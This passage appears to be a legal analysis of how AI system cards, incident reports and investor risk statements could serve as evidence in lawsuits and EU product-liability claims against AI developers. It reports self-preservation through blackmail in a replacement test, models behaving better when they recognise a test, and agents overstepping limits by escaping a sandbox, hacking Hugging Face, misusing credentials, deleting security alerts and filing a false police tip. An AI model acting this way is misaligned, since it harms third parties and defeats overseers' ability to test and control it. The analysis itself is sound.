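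California judges may also decline an Unfair Competition Law case that would require them to make complex policy. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeal court left nursing home staffing levels to the regulator for this reason. The AI companies could add that the legislature considered catastrophic risk and chose, in SB 53, to require disclosure rather than a halt. That argument supports judicial restraint but isn't a complete defence. Under *Cel-Tech*, another statute blocks an unfair competition claim only if the statute bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. A duty to report on a dangerous model does not clearly permit a company to build one.

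In the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers respond "Not So Fast" to the idea of suing before a disaster. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive, but also thinks the case for this particular order is much harder to make. That seems right, and better evidence about the models would not remove most of these obstacles.

### The blackmail test

The best-known finding in any system card comes from Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails. The model could work out from these emails that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

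Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs in which the emails said the new system shared its values and was more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models also attempted blackmail in this test, but less often.

Anthropic had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When given more options, the model strongly preferred legitimate ones, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers. Anthropic described such extreme actions as rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in earlier models. It concluded that the model's concerning behaviour was not a major new risk, partly because the model generally preferred to behave safely and was bad at pursuing harmful aims without help.

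"84%" and "rare" are compatible because the percentage is the rate within one version of one scenario, while "rare" describes the model across the situations Anthropic tried. Either the plaintiff or the company would mislead a jury by quoting only the description that helped its case.

A month later, Anthropic published a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers, including all five that the nonprofits are now suing. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The nonprofits could use the study against Google or OpenAI much as they could use a rival's system card. It could help show notice, but they would need an expert to prove the results.

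### From a test to a prediction

The card is strong evidence that Claude Opus 4 could produce a blackmail threat without anyone asking for one, and that Anthropic knew this by May 2025. Neither point depends on how realistic the scenario was, because one genuine example proves that a behaviour is possible.

Estimating how often the behaviour happens in use also requires knowing how often users put the model in a comparable position. If that happened in one deployment in 100,000, and the model then behaved as it did in the test, there would be about eight blackmail attempts per million deployments, and if it never happened there would be none. Anthropic's test measures only how the model behaves once it is in that position. How often users put it there would have to be estimated from usage records.

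Courts have long dealt with this problem in crash tests and other staged experiments. In *People v. Bonin* (1989), the California Supreme Court explained that an experiment must be relevant, take place under conditions substantially similar to those of the real event, and not waste time or mislead the jury. If an AI agent at a real company leaked an employee's private emails, the employee's lawyer could argue that the blackmail test was similar because both agents had access to private messages and misused them. The developer would point to features of the test that were missing from the real case, such as a threat of replacement and an instruction to the agent to think about its goals.

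Even with a close match, the employee would have to prove causation. They would need the agent's logs to show that the agent leaked the emails, rather than a colleague or an outside hacker.

The nonprofits have an easier task in one respect, because they seek an order about the future and don't have to trace a particular injury to a particular model. But they need evidence of how likely harm is, and a scenario with only two options wasn't designed to provide it.

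### When the model notices the test

In the follow-up study, Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model attempted blackmail 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was in a test.

The model resorted to blackmail less often when it said that the plot was fictional. This undermines the objection that it was only playing along with an obviously fictional plot, because if it had been, blackmail should have been more common in those cases. The gap does not prove that noticing the test caused the better behaviour, since a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions.

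The same gap can make a model's test scores look better than its behaviour in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of 2%, one-fifth of the rate users would encounter in the same situations.

Developers have evidence that such recognition is common. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic reported that the model's output mentioned a suspected test in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated audits. The true share could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some tests. This is better evidence of cause than the blackmail comparison,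 because the researchers changed the recognition instead of only observing it.

A court should therefore give a reassuring result more weight if the developer reports how often the model seemed to notice it was being tested and how it behaved when it did not. Results from real conversations, or from tests built to resemble them, should also count for more. Signs that a model has noticed a test may become harder to find. They often appear in its chain of thought, and OpenAI concedes that GPT-6 Astra's has become harder to monitor.

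### The incidents of 2026

The nonprofits' lawyers open with real events, writing that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment, reached the internet and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later. The platform was Hugging Face. According to Hetzscholdt, the agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations and communicated with one another despite restrictions meant to prevent it. OpenAI acknowledged the attack, Hugging Face published its own findings, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated parts of the incident.

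This incident is far better proof of danger than the blackmail test, because the agents entered a real company's systems without permission. It does not show how the same models behave for ordinary customers, since OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. But the plaintiffs can fairly reply that OpenAI's safeguards were supposed to contain that kind of test.

Anthropic's incidents were more varied and mostly less serious. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The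 site marked the tip as spam, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The lawyers' list of "autonomous cyberattacks and similar 'loss of control' events" includes the false tip and an incident in which Claude got past a paywall to see Georgia's vote counts. Few people would call a spam tip a cyberattack. The lawyers also write that reports of such events grew from dozens to hundreds to thousands. California's own suit alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing. These totals may count different things, and a judge would need a definition of "loss of control" before using either as a measure of risk.

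### What earlier cards had reported

Several system cards had described similar behaviour before the July attack.

| System card | What the developer reported | How close it is to the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | When a hacking test broke, the model gained access to the computer running the test and used it to get the answer | Close: it went outside the intended limits to finish a task |
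| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Blackmail at a fictional company | Distant: the motive and the setting were different |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | During a task, the model used a login credential that it knew belonged to somebody else | Close to Anthropic's incidents |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | In an exercise, the model deleted the security alerts it had set off | Partly: evading detection was the point of the exercise |
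| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | An early version escaped a test environment on instruction, then posted details of the escape on public websites without being asked | Close, for the part nobody had requested |

The oldest entry is the most useful against OpenAI. Twenty-two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI described o1-preview's action as harmless in itself, but also as an example of a model gathering more resources when it could not reach its goal and using them in an unexpected way. The blackmail finding is much better known, but it was a weaker warning of what happened in 2026, because the agents were generally trying to complete a task rather than save themselves.

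The earlier behaviour can prove notice without closely matching the later incident. In *Laird v. T.W. Mather* (1958), a case about a fall on a shop's stairs, the California Supreme Court explained that earlier accidents offered for this purpose need only have been enough to draw the defendant's attention to the danger. OpenAI's o1-preview result probably meets that standard. The Anthropic cards are weaker evidence against OpenAI, but they help show what an expert developer should have known by July 2026.

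Notice would help Hugging Face more than it helps the nonprofits. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it could argue that a company with that history should have isolated its tests better and watched them more closely. Anthropic's suspension of internet access suggests that stricter isolation was practical. Section 1151 might bar the use of that suspension to prove Anthropic's own negligence, but OpenAI could not easily use the rule to exclude another company's precaution. For the nonprofits, the history mainly supports the claim that the companies knew about the problem and have not solved it.

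### Which statements deserve the most weight

Incident reports are the best of the four main kinds of evidence available to the nonprofits. They describe events that happened outside a simulation, usually with a date, and the victim can often confirm or dispute them. A developer has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident. The developer's opinion that the impact was "minimal" is less trustworthy than its account of the events, and its choice of which incidents to publish is the least trustworthy of the three.

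A measured result in a system card comes next. It gives a rate under stated conditions, and another researcher may be able to check that rate. It also proves what the developer knew by a certain date. Its weakness is that those conditions differ from ordinary use.

The lawyers quote a risk factor, or warning to investors, from the amended registration statement that Anthropic filed on 10 November, two days before the suit. Companies file registration statements before selling shares to the public. In the lawyers' summary, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

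This statement has legal force that an interview lacks. Once a registration statement takes effect, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable to investors for material falsehoods and misleading omissions in it, generally without proof that anyone meant to deceive. But this liability also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because investors rarely sue over a warning that proved unnecessary. Anthropic's warning also describes the size of a possible loss without giving its probability. It is good evidence that the company took the possibility of catastrophe seriously enough to tell investors, but it does little to show that a catastrophe is likely.

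Comparing a risk factor with an incident report can reveal more than the risk factor alone. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), a federal appeals court held that a company may mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A developer's warning that its agents "could" act without permission might therefore be deceptive if they had already done so.

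Executives' forecasts are the weakest evidence, though they occupy much of the complaint's introduction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. This is a personal estimate with no published calculation behind it. It covers the whole future of AI, including what governments and other companies do, so it cannot show how much of the danger would come from Anthropic's next model. A judge might still find it relevant to whether the companies' conduct is "unfair", since some California courts decide this by weighing the harm of a practice against its usefulness. Even a much smaller chance of mass death would outweigh most commercial benefits.

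Some of the quotations may not be admissible against the companies being sued. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, so he cannot have been speaking for it. Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, long before SpaceX had an AI laboratory. A statement by one company's chief executive is not a party admission by the other four, although the lawyers repeatedly write that "Defendants" have told the public about the danger.

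The companies also have to explain these statements without hurting their defense in a separate suit. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing in public to slow down. If the companies call the danger speculative to defeat the nonprofits, the users will ask why they needed to slow down together. The nonprofits will quote them if they call it serious, and that argument may not help against the users anyway, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would endanger public safety.

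## European law: when a claimant can demand the records behind a card

An American plaintiff whose complaint survives a motion to dismiss can compel the company to hand over internal documents. Many European courts have traditionally allowed much less, so an injured person there might have little evidence beyond what the manufacturer chose to publish. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, lets a claimant with a plausible case ask a court to order disclosure. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault.

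### Products, injuries and dates

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, list AI systems as an example of software and treat their providers as manufacturers. American courts have not yet settled either point.

Developers still have one good argument, because the recitals also exclude "information". In *VI v Krone* (2021), a newspaper mistakenly advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader followed the advice. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue that a harmful reply is also information. The claimant would answer that she is suing over the software that produced the reply,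 and could cite the recital that keeps a manufacturer liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Her argument seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it.

The directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and loss of data, but it excludes property used only for work and data used for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. Privacy breaches, discrimination and purely financial losses do not qualify on their own, and only natural persons can claim. Authors therefore cannot claim under the directive over training data, and a company such as Hugging Face cannot claim over a hacking attack.

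The new directive covers products launched after 8 December 2026. It first said "after 9 December", which left products launched on the 9th under neither the new directive nor the old one from 1985, and a correction in May 2026 fixed this. GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 came out in November, so the old rules govern them as first released. A later update could bring a product under the new rules if it amounts to a "substantial modification". Where product safety law sets no test of its own, an update qualifies if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the risk. A developer could argue that its updates fail this test because it plans for frequent updates and each one makes the model safer.

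A claimant's position also depends on whether her country has written the directive into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer 2026. Twelve member states had draft legislation, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Some of these countries have probably passed their laws since. Where a government is late, a claimant generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. She can ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, or try to sue the state for the delay.

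### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant must present "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". The court then orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. This is a stricter requirement than the American plausibility standard in *Twombly*, under which a plaintiff needs only to allege facts. Because a European claimant needs some evidence before she can get any from the company, a published system card is more valuable to her than to an American plaintiff at the pleading stage.

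Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but courts must presume some of these in certain situations. The defendant may rebut any presumption.

| What the court presumes | What triggers it | What a system card can add |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | It helps the claimant get the order |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Little, unless the developer describes the breach |
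| A defect | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Little |
| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A description of the failure, but rarely of its effect on people |
| A defect, causation or both | Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she cannot fully prove is likely | Test results that make a defect more likely |

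### A claim in Lithuania

Suppose a developer launches a chatbot in Lithuania in February 2027. The developer reports in the system card that the model responded acceptably to 98% of single prompts about delusional beliefs but in only 81% of long conversations. Rasa, an invented user, talks to the chatbot every night for four months. The chatbot repeatedly agrees that her neighbours are spying on her, and she is eventually admitted to hospital with psychosis.

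Rasa first has to prove her injury. The recitals call for medically certified damage that affects her general health and could require treatment. She needs her psychiatrist's records to prove this, and the card won't help.

The card is most useful at the next stage, when the claimant asks for disclosure. Her conversations show what the chatbot told her, her medical records show what happened to her, and the card shows that the developer had measured a similar weakness. Together these should make her claim plausible. The card alone would not, because a score for the model in general doesn't connect the model to her illness.

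She should ask specifically for the long test conversations, the grading instructions, the results for the version she used, and the filters that were active on her account. The court can refuse a request for "all documents about safety" as a non-specific search. The court can also order the developer to compile scattered evidence into a new document and present it in a form she can understand. She may have a weaker claim to the staff emails that American plaintiffs want most, since liability under the directive does not depend on what the company knew. The developer can request evidence too, and would probably ask for her earlier medical history.

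Suppose the developer complies, and the records show that the model failed in 4% of conversations after ten messages and 35% after a hundred. These figures are much stronger evidence than the 81% in the card, because they suggest that the length of the conversation was itself the problem. Rasa still has to show that the chatbot lacked the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. The developer will say that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. Rasa will reply that nobody expects one to reinforce a delusion for four months, and that the developer could foresee that vulnerable people would use it.

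The developer cannot avoid liability just by disclosing the weakness, since under the recitals a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. Its terms of service cannot limit its liability to the claimant, although a court may reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault. If the developer later releases a better version, Article 7 prevents a court from finding the older one defective for that reason alone. A European claimant making the Raines' argument from the GPT-5 card would therefore need more evidence than the newer model's higher score.

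Causation will probably be the hardest part. Psychosis has many causes, and a court would have few earlier judgments to help it decide whether psychosis is "typical" of this defect. Rasa would do better to rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty. She would have to show that the defect was a likely cause of her illness, but she would not have to explain how the model works inside. She would need the dated conversations and a psychiatrist who can compare them with the course of her symptoms.

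If the developer refuses to disclose the records, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. Rasa does not have to prove that the company meant to deprive her of evidence, as she would for lost electronic records in an American federal court. But the refusal does not establish that the defect caused her harm, so she could still lose the case.

The card also weakens one of the developer's defences. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. A developer that published the weakness on launch day can hardly prove this. Countries that already exclude this defence may continue to do so, as Finland will, according to Reed Smith. New exclusions must be proportionate, limited to specific categories of products and justified by the public interest. Finland and Sweden propose a looser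 test than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or more lenient national rules.

### Secrets and defensive documents

Companies object that disclosure orders will expose trade secrets. The concern is partly justified for AI developers, because leaked test conversations could end up in training data and become useless for testing later models. Under Article 9, courts must weigh confidentiality before ordering disclosure and can protect secrets afterwards. The recitals suggest limiting who may read the documents or attend hearings, and supplying redacted copies. These measures should work for test conversations, because Rasa's expert can study them without making them public.

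The directive is less effective against defensive record-keeping. Reed Smith advises companies to review which documents they keep and to protect privileged legal analysis, warning that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged. That is ordinary legal advice, but a cautious company might go further by testing less or having outside lawyers supervise the tests. It might also leave the 81% figure out of its next card so that the next claimant has less evidence that their claim is plausible.

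Under the directive, a company's ignorance of a defect is no defence if someone could have discovered it. The presumption of a defect also discourages companies from withholding records that exist. But a court can order disclosure only of evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer that never tested long conversations has no results to hand over. Closing that gap requires a separate duty to create records. For example, under the recitals, a product that lacks legally required logging is presumed defective.

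### What the AI Act makes developers write down

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act imposes some duties of this kind on providers of general-purpose models, with exceptions for some open-source models. Providers must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. The documentation must include the number of parameters, a measure of model size that OpenAI declined to publish for GPT-4. Providers must also give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training content.

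Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the main dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

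Neither article requires a system card. The closest equivalent is the Safety and Security Model Report in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which providers may sign to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

The provider sends the model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model reaches the market. It may redact the report only where national security law requires. In the report, the provider must justify the decision to release the model and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how each relevant evaluation worked and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The samples and conditions would partly fill two of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found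 in the 2025 reports on weapons tests.

Signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The AI Office must keep the full report confidential, so Rasa would have to ask the court to order the developer to disclose its own copy. The full report might not help her much, because it deals with large-scale dangers and a developer could write a complete one without testing how the model responds to one user's delusions. The system card in her case contains more about her problem because the developer chose to cover it.

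An incident report might be more useful. Under the Code, a signatory that suspects its model was involved in serious harm to someone's physical or mental health must send the AI Office an initial report within 15 days, or within 10 days if the person died.

A court would presume a defect from a breach of Article 53 or 55 only if the rule broken was a product safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A similar condition keeps SB 53 out of most chatbot cases in California. The duty to keep a technical file does not seem intended to prevent psychiatric injury. The duty to assess harmful manipulation is closer, but the developer would argue that it concerns harm on a much larger scale.

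### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require providers to restrict or withdraw them. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to its requests, but the fines do not compensate anyone who was harmed.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July, made the office the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company develops both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. That should cover ChatGPT. The omnibus also postponed the rules for many "high-risk" systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

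The office first used its powers in response to the agents that escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attack on Hugging Face and a Claude model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

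*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best argument may be that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase does not easily describe an agent that escaped from a test nobody meant to run on the open internet. People familiar with the matter suggested instead treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

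### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including claims brought by companies and claims over harms such as discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Without the directive, those claims depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

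In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the law to cover testing and development. That would fill a gap in the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.
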